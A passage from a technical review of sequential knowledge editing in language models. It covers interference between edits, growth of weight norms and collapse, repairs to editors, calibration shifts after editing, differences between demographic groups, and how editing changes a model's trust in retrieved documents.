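The damage depends heavily on whether the edits share a direction. Suppose every δ_i has length 1 and every overlap is 0.1, so each edit moves the untouched fact's output by 0.1. If 1,000 of these moves point in random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add. The sum is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, which makes the total shift √10, or about 3.2 times the length of one δ_i. If all the moves point the same way, their lengths add, and the total shift is 100 times the length of one δ_i.

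Interference also adds up for facts that an editor wrote earlier. In a run of 1,000 edits, the first is exposed to interference from the 999 later ones and the last to none, so tests of recent edits will show better results than tests of old ones.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 subjects from CounterFact in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B. In every layer of every model, most overlaps were close to zero but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap of 1.00, as did "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit to that layer that made the model call Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same for Bukovsky. The average overlap can therefore be low even when an edit affects a few other facts almost as much as its target.

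The paper explains the overlaps by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A three-dimensional space can have only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. Larger models in the same family had less overlap. The paper calls superposition the fundamental reason that long runs of edits fail. That seems too strong, because later repairs keep the same models working for many thousands of edits even though their keys overlap just as much. Overlap makes interference possible, but how fast the damage builds up also depends on the size and direction of the edits.

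### How the weights grow

Liu and colleagues, in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why later edits tend to be larger. They track the norm of the edited matrix, ‖W‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If C is the identity matrix, one edit changes the norm as follows:

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here v_old is the matrix's current output for the edited key. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. For example, the identity matrix in two dimensions has a squared norm of 2 and maps k = (1, 0) to v_old = (1, 0). A new value of (0, 1) has the same length as v_old, so the squared norm stays at 2. A new value of (0, 2) is longer and raises the squared norm to 5.

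The editor finds v_new by starting from the current output and adding a correction. A larger matrix gives larger outputs, so the new values also get longer, and writing them in makes the matrix larger still. In measurements on real edits, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², and the new value's rose faster. Under that assumption the expected squared norm grows exponentially:

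E‖W_n‖² ≈ Rⁿ E‖W₀‖² + α(Rⁿ − 1), with R > 1

If R were 1.001 and α were zero, the squared norm would grow to 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000. The actual norms of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J under MEMIT rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the formula predicts, and edit success fell as they rose. The activations on 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits also drifted from their original distribution, much further after 500 edits than after 100.

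*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the norm can grow at most linearly under methods such as MEMIT, which ignore earlier edits when computing a new one, and at most logarithmically under methods such as AlphaEdit, which take earlier keys into account. The proof assumes that the keys and the required changes stay below a fixed length. As a model nears collapse, those lengths can grow with the weights, and then the limits no longer rule out an explosion. The feedback loop in *Norm Anchors* is a case in which the assumption fails, so the two results are compatible.

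### Repairs to the update

The repair in *Norm Anchors* is one line of code that rescales each new value vector to a fixed length while keeping its direction. The researchers measure this length beforehand from trial edits on the original model. On Llama 3 8B, the repair delayed collapse from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit.

This repair allowed about 20,000 single edits without clear degradation, but locality scores on CounterFact still fell. On Llama 3 8B, locality dropped from 89.8% to 60.4%. A model that has lost all its knowledge scores about 50% on this measure, so the repaired model's score was closer to that than to its original score. On Qwen2.5 7B, the drop was smaller, from 86.2% to 73.2%.

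RLEdit and UltraEdit belong to a different family of methods, which compute weight changes from gradients. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the stability of both methods over many edits to a shared step they call lifelong normalization. The editor keeps a running mean and spread of the gradients from all edits so far, subtracts the mean from each new gradient and divides the result by the spread. Subtracting the mean removes the direction that the edits have in common, which would otherwise add up as in the 100-times case above. Dividing by the spread limits the size of each change.

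The researchers strengthened this normalization step in an editor called StableEdit, which makes some practice edits first so that the running statistics start out reliable. When they removed the normalization, edit success on Mistral 7B was 39.13%, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14%. They called this a "dramatic collapse", but the edits had not worked and the model itself looked unharmed.

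Other repairs trim each weight change after an editor has computed it. RECT, from Gu and colleagues, keeps the entries that change most relative to the original weights and sets the rest of the change to zero. Spectral methods break a matrix into simple components of different strengths. AdaEdit drops the weakest components of a change, while SPHERE keeps the change away from the main directions of the original matrix. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, RECT, AdaEdit, SPHERE and a similar method called PRUNE each delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The researchers tested trimming alone, using a version of AlphaEdit without its record of earlier edits. Trimming may work better with a more stable editor.

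The same paper offers a more thorough repair. Its editor calculates each change against the original weights and uses a running record of all earlier keys, so every step gives the same result as one large batch edit. The norm's growth then has a limit that does not depend on the number of edits. The equivalence is exact only when the editor changes a single layer, or several layers independently. On Qwen3 8B, edit success fell from 98.8% after 1,000 single edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But locality on CounterFact was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

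### How far the test conditions matter

An editor that survives one test can fail another. Two of these papers ran roughly 20,000 ZsRE edits on Llama 3 8B. *Norm Anchors* used the base model and made one edit at a time, while Ma and colleagues used the chat version and batches of 100. Edit success, in percent, was:

| Method | Single edits | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.1 | 36.8 |
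| MEMIT | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.3 | 86.1 |
| UltraEdit | 77.6 | 90.1 |
| RLEdit | 81.6 | 91.1 |
| Norm anchors | 93.2 | – |
| StableEdit | – | 90.6 |

AlphaEdit seems to fail in one column but is competitive in the other. Batch size probably explains much of the difference, since editing in batches of 100 changes the weights about 200 times instead of 19,000. But the models also differ between the columns, and AlphaEdit scored zero in the same batched test on Mistral 7B.

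WikiBigEdit, the collection of Wikidata changes from Thede and colleagues, has about 3,350 questions per day of changes, which suggests how many edits real updating could require. At that rate, an editor that collapses after 4,000 edits would last little more than a day, although few maintainers would want to apply every Wikidata change.

Retrieval and continued training with LoRA beat the editors that Thede and colleagues tested on that stream, but newer editors can handle more edits. Ma and colleagues used StableEdit to make 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and reached 72.4% edit success. At their measured speed of 0.10 seconds per edit, the run would take about 14 hours, compared with about 35 days for AlphaEdit. They compared StableEdit with other editors but not with retrieval, so it isn't clear that editing is now the better choice.

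Their locality score is also easy to misread. It rose from 38.9% before editing to 53.8% after 500,000 edits. The test must compare the model's answers with those in the dataset, because the unedited model would score 100% if its answers were compared with its own. The rise therefore means that the answers to at least 14.9% of the supposedly unrelated questions changed. Many changed for the better, but locality is meant to measure whether answers stay the same.

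### Collapse with published settings

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, observed collapse while studying a different question. After 1,000 edits with published settings, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral 7B (24.3%) and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral 7B (21.3%). MEMIT on Qwen scored 60.5%, compared with 62.75% before editing. Anand reports that edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal throughout these runs.

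A model can lose general ability and still score well on edit success, because edit-success tests cover only the edited facts. Anand's models, for example, kept the edits but lost the ability to answer exam questions. In the most extreme collapses, the model loses the edits along with everything else, so edit success drops too, as it did for MEMIT in the table above.

Anand estimated C, the matrix of key statistics, from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to save computation. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both depend on this estimate, so the added noise could have made them less stable than they are with the published setup. Anand points out that both methods used the same statistics, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't show that either would collapse with the larger sample.

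The sample can't explain the LoRA result, because LoRA doesn't use C. The MEMIT result also agrees with Li and colleagues, who saw Mistral fall to 24.6% after 100 MEMIT edits. The *Norm Anchors* results for AlphaEdit on Qwen show the same combination of good editing scores and a broken model. Edit success was 84.6% and locality was 69.0% after 20,877 CounterFact edits, but the paper says general ability followed trends like those on Llama 3, where AlphaEdit's language-understanding scores had dropped to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

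Anand's results for AlphaEdit also varied with the order of the same 1,000 edits and with the batch size:

| Qwen2.5 7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75 | 9.8 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75 | 29.0 |
| AlphaEdit, original order | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| AlphaEdit, second order | 24.5 | 1,766.2 |
| AlphaEdit, third order | 51.75 | 15.3 |
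| AlphaEdit, batches of 50 | 22.75 | 63.1 |
| AlphaEdit, batches of 200 | 57.5 | 11.9 |

A maintainer who tried only the third order might have concluded that AlphaEdit was damaging but usable. A number of edits that is safe in one run may therefore be unsafe in the next, even with the same model, method and facts.

### Cheap checks for collapse

A short general test catches most of the collapses described here if the tester repeats it during the run. Qwen edited with AlphaEdit still scored 62.5% on MMLU after 100 edits, so a single early check would have missed the failure. It also helps to use more than one kind of task and to have the model write out its answers, since arithmetic and common-sense scores sometimes fell before MMLU scores did. With fast inference software, Li and colleagues ran all 1,319 GSM8K questions on Llama 2 7B in 5 minutes, while the full MMLU took 103 minutes. Reading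 a few of the written answers is enough to spot empty or repetitive output.

Checking the norm of each edited matrix takes even less compute, because it doesn't require running the model. A moderate rise doesn't by itself indicate collapse. In the 10,000-edit run on Qwen3 8B, the norm of one edited layer grew from 170 to 212 between the first 1,000 edits and the last, and MMLU fell only two points. Accelerating growth is more worrying. Perplexity is useful as a warning but can't identify a collapse by itself, since gentle LoRA and the first AlphaEdit run had nearly the same perplexity but MMLU scores 35 points apart.

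These checks detect collapse because its effects are so large. Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points for a score near 63%. Such a test easily detects a fall to 27%, but it could miss a real loss of 3 points, and it can't detect newly wrong answers that are offset by newly right ones. It also misses changes in abilities that its questions don't test. Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score at exactly 62.75%, yet Anand found that the same model had become much worse at judging which documents to believe.

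## Confidence after editing: calibration and differences between groups of people

A benchmark score also doesn't measure how confident a model is in its answers. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, give the example of a help desk that sends out a model's answer only if its probability is above a threshold and passes other questions to a human operator. More wrong answers go out if editing makes the model overconfident, while operators spend time on questions the model had answered correctly if editing makes it underconfident.

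### Three calibration scores

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

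Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Most of a model's answers may fall into one or two of these bins, which leaves the others nearly empty. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) avoids this by using R bins with equal numbers of answers:

ACE = (1/R) Σ |acc(r) − conf(r)|

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count bins give more accurate estimates, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that they make comparisons less sensitive to the number of bins.

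Neither score distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore dropped the absolute value to get a signed miscalibration score (MCS):

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) (conf(b) − acc(b))

A positive score means overconfidence, and a negative score means underconfidence. This sum always equals the model's average confidence minus its overall accuracy, regardless of how the bins are chosen.

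The signed score can hide large errors because it is an average. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 80% of them right. It gives the other half with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 60% right. The signed score is ½(−0.2) + ½(0.2) = 0, while the calibration error is ½(0.2) + ½(0.2) = 0.2. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, each 0.1 in this example. Their sum is the calibration error and their difference is the signed score.

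Even this split misses opposite errors that cancel out within a bin, as Ao and colleagues point out. Suppose a model answers every question about people with a confidence of 0.7, and is right 90% of the time about Europeans and 50% of the time about Africans. If the test has equal numbers of questions about each group, accuracy in the bin is 70% and all three scores are zero. The tester has to score the two groups separately to see that the model's confidence is 0.2 too low for Europeans and 0.2 too high for Africans.

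### Underconfidence about edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues edited ten open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: five base models and their chat versions, which developers had trained further on human feedback. They used ROME, MEND and IKE (a form of in-context editing). They asked each edited question in its original wording and as a paraphrase, counting the old answer as correct before the edit and the new answer as correct afterwards.

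On the original wording, ROME brought Llama 3 8B to 98.6% accuracy with a signed score of −0.045. On paraphrases, accuracy was 69.0% and the signed score was −0.143, so the model's average confidence was only about 0.55. The signed scores on paraphrases of the Wikidata edits were:

| Model | Before | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.032 | −0.104 | 0.072 | −0.073 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.104 | 0.030 | 0.209 | 0.010 |
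| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.076 | −0.143 | 0.066 | −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.132 | −0.081 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.123 | −0.143 | 0.034 | −0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.038 | −0.086 | 0.194 | −0.158 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.031 | −0.157 | −0.013 | −0.158 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | −0.016 | −0.126 | 0.065 | −0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.015 | −0.021 | −0.011 | −0.191 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.053 | −0.005 | 0.088 | −0.128 |

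The score fell in all ten models with ROME and in nine with IKE. It rose in eight with MEND, but many of MEND's edits had failed, with accuracy on these paraphrases between 1% and 48%. A failed edit can look like overconfidence because the model may still give the old answer with high confidence, and that answer now counts as wrong.

Every chat model had a higher score than its base model, both before editing and after ROME. Training on human feedback seems to raise confidence while successful edits lower it, so the two shifts can partly cancel. For the chat version of Llama 2, ROME reduced the score from 0.104 to 0.030 and the calibration error from 0.107 to 0.066. But a signed score near zero can hide errors, as in the worked example. After ROME, the base version of Mistral had a signed score of 0.000 on ZsRE paraphrases but a calibration error of 0.074.

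Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that edited models are underconfident because an editing method only has to make the new answer more probable than the alternatives. After that, nothing raises the probability further to match the model's accuracy. They present this as a possible explanation that needs a mathematical analysis.

Part of the shift may come from the scoring. Confidence can't go below 0 or above 1, so a model with low accuracy has little room to be underconfident, and one with high accuracy has little room to be overconfident. Successful edits greatly raised accuracy, which by itself makes a negative score more likely. Qwen2.5 is the extreme case, since both versions scored 0% before editing and so could not have been underconfident. That 0% is suspicious, because Anand found 174 of 500 factual questions that the chat version answered correctly and confidently in three different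 wordings. A fairer test would compare edited facts with unedited ones that the model answers equally well.

Hasegawa and colleagues left runs of multiple edits to future work, but Anand measured calibration error after 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, as part of general tests that included MMLU. The error was 0.296 before editing, 0.299 after gentle LoRA and between 0.311 and 0.340 after MEMIT, depending on the order of the edits. Adding random noise to the original weights gave 0.286 to 0.313, so most of these differences are too small to attribute to editing.

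One of the AlphaEdit runs that collapsed to chance on MMLU had a calibration error of 0.273, lower than the unedited model's. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that guesses among four options and always reports a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The help desk also needs a model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and a good calibration score doesn't guarantee that.

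### Seesaw-CF and differences between groups

The main evidence on differences between groups of people comes from *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024), which introduces Seesaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 edits to facts about people and more than 700,000 short test prompts. The edits change a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, birthplace or native language. The researchers applied MEMIT to GPT-J and to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They also tested MEND and constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J.

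One test asks about other people for whom the edit's new answer was already true. After an edit changes Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language from Dutch to English, for example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is". The score is the change in the gap between the probabilities of "English" and "Dutch", so a negative score means that the model has become less confident in the right answer. The researchers averaged these scores by race, region and gender. Some of the results for GPT-J were:

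| Edited property | Method | Black | East Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship | MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Citizenship | MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Birthplace | Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Birthplace | MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Birthplace | MEMIT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models become less confident about Asian and African subjects in particular. The citizenship edits with MEND support this, but other results don't. Birthplace edits with MEND reduced confidence more for white people than for Asian or African people, and MEMIT raised it for all three groups. In the four newer models, most changes were smaller than 0.01. The paper also gives one GPT-J result, for the citizenship of people from East Asia after MEMIT edits, as 0.09 in one table and −0.09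 in another.

A positive score isn't always a good sign either. When MEND edited one person's gender, the score rose by at least 0.89 in every racial group tested. Since the test only covered people who already had the new gender, the edit may have made the model assign that gender to everyone.

Accuracy fell more on other facts about the edited person. With MEMIT, editing someone's gender reduced GPT-J's accuracy on that person's field of work from 24% to 7%, and accuracy fell by 31 to 33 percentage points in Llama 2 and both versions of Mistral. Halevy and colleagues read this as evidence of gender bias. However, editing a birthplace reduced accuracy on the same questions by about as much, and the RippleEdits results show that facts about an edited subject are easily damaged in general.

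The researchers also compared longer texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. Three people judged 252 pairs, scoring each flaw as 1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before and 0 if there was no difference. The average score was 0.51 for sexism after gender edits and 0.17 for xenophobia after citizenship edits. One edited model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". Most of the gender edits changed men into women, so the comparison mixes the effect of editing with whatever bias GPT-J already had about women. Text from the unedited model about real women would have helped to separate the two.

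Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with current models and editors, but there is a reason to expect differences between groups. ROME and MEMIT limit damage on keys that are common in Wikipedia text, which gives little protection to people whom Wikipedia rarely covers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that protect popular facts first. If coverage differs between groups, the damage might too, but this is untested.

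### Using an edit to correct confidence

Ordinary editing methods are poorly suited to adjusting confidence because they push the model toward a single answer. *LFTF* (2025) describes an attempt to remove gender bias from Llama 3.2 3B with ROME, MEND and similar methods. The original model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53% of the time and "he" 2% of the time. After editing, it used "he" 100% of the time and never "she".

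*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduced SoftEdit, an editor designed to teach a model a whole distribution of answers. Each edit consists of a question, several plausible answers and the share of people who gave each one. SoftEdit trains a small change to the model's last layer so that the probabilities of the answers' first tokens match those shares and the model completes each answer correctly. Two further terms in the training objective extend the change to similar questions and limit it where a different answer should clearly be the most likely. SoftEdit stores the change separately and applies it only when a new question closely matches the edited one.

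The researchers tested it on commonsense questions with many acceptable answers. "Match" below is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the human one, so 1 is a perfect match. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Match, edited questions | Match, reworded questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
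| Fine-tuning, single answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, distribution | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| AlphaEdit, single answer | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit, distribution | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

SoftEdit's calibration also stayed fairly stable over thousands of sequential edits, while calibration deteriorated after a few hundred edits with editors that change the shared weights. But SoftEdit still changed the answers to 24% of unrelated questions, so its better calibration came with a large side effect.

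These results suggest that a maintainer who knows the right probabilities can correct the model's confidence on particular questions. Qiu and colleagues didn't try to repair shifts caused by earlier factual edits, and a maintainer usually doesn't know which unedited facts have shifted. Qiu and colleagues also aimed to match the spread of human answers, which can differ from how often the model is right.

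Temperature scaling is a correction that takes less computation. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes the model either more confident across all its answers or less confident across all of them. In the worked example with two halves, any temperature that helps one half makes the other worse. Qiu and colleagues found that such global corrections didn't help, because different questions needed different changes and a single temperature can't reorder the answers.

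Using separate temperatures may work better than using one. Ao and colleagues adjusted the temperature for each class in image and text classifiers. In their most striking case, an image model's calibration error fell from 17.4% to 8.9% with one temperature and to 0.8% with separate ones. It would be natural to try one temperature for edited facts and another for everything else, but the system would first have to identify which questions concern an edited fact.

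### Breaking confidence down

Before correcting these shifts, a tester has to score edited and unedited facts separately, and score different groups of people separately within each set. If edited facts make up 5% of a test and the model is underconfident on them by 0.143, as Llama 3 8B was on paraphrases after ROME, they change the overall signed score by only 0.007.

Testers also need to measure a model's confidence for each group before editing, or they could blame editing for a gap that was already there. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (2025) tested five unedited models on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found differences in confidence of up to 40% across demographic attributes such as body type and socio-economic status.

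Calibration error tends to come out too high when bins contain few answers, which is a problem for small groups. In a bin of ten answers that each have a 50% chance of being right, luck alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 between accuracy and a correct confidence of 0.5. With 100 answers, the gap is about 0.04. A minority with few test questions can look worse calibrated than a majority even if the model is equally well calibrated for both. Using the same number of questions for each group makes the comparison fairer. The signed score doesn't have this upward bias, so it is worth reporting next to the calibration error even though its positive and negative errors tend to cancel.

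## A thousand edits, the same test score, and worse judgment of documents

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to a language model with the user's question. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer depends on which of the two the model follows. Anand tested whether 1,000 edits change which one it follows for facts that none of the edits touched. Gentle LoRA had left the MMLU score unchanged, but this test revealed the harm it had done.

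### Scoring memory against a passage

Each test uses a question that no edit concerns. The remembered answer, y_mem, is the one the unedited model gives without any document, and y_alt is a competing answer. Anand puts a passage c before the question q and computes the log-odds between the two answers:

M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

If the model gives the alternative a probability of 0.6 and the remembered answer 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1. Anand then sets the sign so that a positive score always means the model favors the answer in the passage, and calls the result A. The question, the passage and both answers stay the same before and after editing, so any change in A comes from the model.

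Each question has four passages:

- One agrees with the remembered answer.
- One presents the alternative as a genuine update.
- One states the alternative as a plain but false claim.
- One backs the alternative with authority it doesn't have.

The agreeing passage and the plain false claim differ only in the answer, which helps separate trust in the passage from a preference for a particular answer. A good model should follow the update and reject the two false passages. A model that follows passages more readily will do better on updates and worse on false claims. Anand scores the four kinds separately because a combined rate could hide both changes.

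All three contradicting passages name the same alternative, so only the way a passage is written distinguishes an update from a false claim. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews experiments in which assertive wording made models follow a passage more often in controlled tests but was almost uncorrelated with how much they used real documents. Anand's passages may therefore test only part of what judging real documents requires.

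### Why the average change misleads

Suppose the scores for five false claims are −20, −1, 6, 7 and 8 before editing and −6, 1, 1, 2 and 2 afterwards. The mean is 0 both times. The number of positive scores rises from three to four, so the model follows false claims more often after editing, even though the median change of −5 suggests that it relies on passages less. The clearest change is the fall in standard deviation from 10.5 to 3.0.

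Anand saw the same pattern in a pilot with LoRA. After 1,000 edits, scores on false claims had fallen by 2.70 on average and by 6.06 at the median, yet the model followed the passage more often. The standard deviation of A fell from 12.08 to 5.56. Anand therefore reports a spread ratio, the standard deviation after editing divided by the one before, which was 0.46 here.

A smaller spread means the model's preference depends less on the particular fact. That isn't harmful in itself. If editing halved every score, the model would make the same choices and still be most confident about the same ones.

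### The risk-coverage curve

To test whether the change does harm, Anand measures selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high, as when the help desk passes uncertain questions to a human operator. Confidence here is the absolute value of A.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the whole curve:

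AURC = ∫₀¹ risk(coverage) d(coverage)

A lower area is better. For a short list, the area is the average of the error rates after the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. Here are five invented answers, in order of confidence, before and after an edit that changes only the order:

| Answers given | Before: newest answer | Before: error rate | After: newest answer | After: error rate |
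|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | Wrong | 1.00 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | Right | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | Right | 0.33 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.25 | Right | 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.40 |
| AURC | | 0.13 | | 0.50 |

Two of the five answers are wrong in both cases, so accuracy hasn't changed. But the new order is worse than random, because a random order would give an expected error rate of 0.40 at every coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes for the general case.

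AURC rises when right decisions become wrong, contrary to Anand's claim that it moves only when editing changes the order of confidence. If the third answer in the original list became wrong too, the area would increase from 0.13 to 0.29 without reordering.

Traub and colleagues also object that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. They propose dividing the number of questions the system answered wrongly by the total number of questions, including those it declined. In the example, the area calculated this way doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, while AURC nearly quadruples. Anand reports only AURC.

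### The experiment and its controls

The main model was the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, and the edits were 1,000 false facts from CounterFact. The test used the 174 questions that the unedited model had answered correctly and confidently, none of which shared a subject with an edit. LoRA made the edits one at a time, and MEMIT made them in batches of 100. Anand chose the settings for the gentle version of LoRA using only edit success and locality.

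Choosing facts the model was sure of creates a problem, because extreme scores tend to move toward the middle after any disturbance. The size of the edits could matter too. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that thousands of MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B increased the norm of the edited matrices more than tenfold. Anand used several controls to separate these effects from those of editing:

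- The no-edit control repeats the evaluation on an unchanged model, to check that the procedure doesn't produce a change by itself. It reproduced the original scores exactly.
- Norm-matched noise adds random changes to the same layers, of the same size as the edits, to test whether any change that large does the harm.
- A series of five noise levels shows how much harm general damage does as it increases.
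- Damage-matched noise is strong enough to lower MMLU slightly more than MEMIT did.
- Shuffled targets apply the same editing procedure but give each edit another fact's new answer, to test whether the procedure does the harm regardless of what it writes.
- Temperature matching rescales the unedited model's confidence to the edited model's level, to test for a uniform change in confidence.

Anand gives no result for the temperature control. A uniform rescaling of the scores could explain a smaller spread but not a higher AURC, since it would leave the scores in the same order.

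### Results after 1,000 edits

The spread ratios below are for plain false claims:

| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread ratio | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Norm-matched noise | 62.5 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 61.0 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
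| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25 | 26.0 | – | 0.088 |

Gentle LoRA raised AURC about 20 times as much as the matched noise did. The ratio is large partly because the noise barely changed AURC, so the difference of about 0.10 is more informative. AlphaEdit's figure is of little use for assessing judgment of documents because the model had collapsed. Gentle LoRA hardly changed calibration error on the general tests, so measuring that would not have revealed the problem either.

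The harm was greatest among the most confident quarter of decisions, where a system would rely on the model most. The error rate there rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand says accuracy understates the harm about threefold, which implies the overall error rate rose by roughly 4 points. Newly wrong decisions therefore probably account for some of the rise in AURC, and the changed confidence ranking for the rest.

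The two main editors moved the model in opposite directions. The median score fell by 8.47 with gentle LoRA, which made the model more stubborn, and rose by 1.69 with MEMIT, which made it more credulous. Anand also fitted a statistical model to 58,464 before-and-after differences, from runs of 100 and 1,000 edits. Adding up its coefficients gives the average change in A for each kind of passage, compared with no editing:

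| | Agreeing | Genuine update | Plain false claim | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, gentle | −11.31 | −8.81 | −5.72 | −3.60 |
| MEMIT | −2.31 | 1.76 | 3.08 | 3.59 |
| Norm-matched noise | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Both editors raised the model's trust in false authority relative to its trust in genuine updates. Gentle LoRA made the model less willing to follow any passage, but it reduced trust in updates much more than trust in false authority. MEMIT increased trust in all the contradicting passages, and in the false ones most. Individual facts may have changed in opposite directions, since these are averages, but the averages support the claim about judgment more directly than the spread ratio does.

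### Could general damage explain the harm?

Norm-matched noise is a weak control because a random change rarely aligns with the keys that real text produces, whereas an edit is designed to act on one of them. The noise left perplexity almost unchanged, while gentle LoRA roughly tripled it, from 9.80 to 28.96. The damage to the two models therefore differed, even though their MMLU scores were similar.

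The strongest noise comes closer to gentle LoRA's perplexity, at 25.97, and it raised AURC by 0.088, about 80% as much as gentle LoRA did. General damage could therefore account for most of the harm if perplexity is the measure of damage. It could not if the measure is MMLU, because the noise cut that score to 37.25% and gentle LoRA didn't lower it. Neither measure is clearly the right one to match on. Perplexity had already reached 22.1 after 100 gentle edits, perhaps because training on short factual statements made the model assign lower probability to ordinary prose, which doesn't necessarily mean it lost ability.

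MEMIT provides stronger evidence than gentle LoRA, which Anand presents as the cleanest case. MEMIT's perplexity rose only to 11.5. The damage-matched noise did slightly worse on both general measures, with 56.5% on MMLU and a perplexity of 12.4, but barely changed the spread on false claims. MEMIT's spread ratio was 0.366 lower than the noise's (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). The difference was also clear for genuine updates and false authority, but not for agreeing passages. The noise did reproduce most of MEMIT's median shift (1.25 compared with 1.69), so that shift may be ordinary damage, while the loss of spread seems specific to editing.

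The apparently unchanged MMLU score is also imprecise, because the test probably had only 400 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.4 points. The change between two models is less uncertain if both answer the same questions, but if 40 answers flipped between right and wrong, its standard error would still be about 1.6 points. MMLU rose to 64.5% with the mildest noise in the series, and aggressive LoRA scored 66.5% after 100 edits, so random movement of a few points is evidently common. Gentle LoRA could therefore have caused a real loss of 2 or 3 points, but not one as large as the strongest noise caused.

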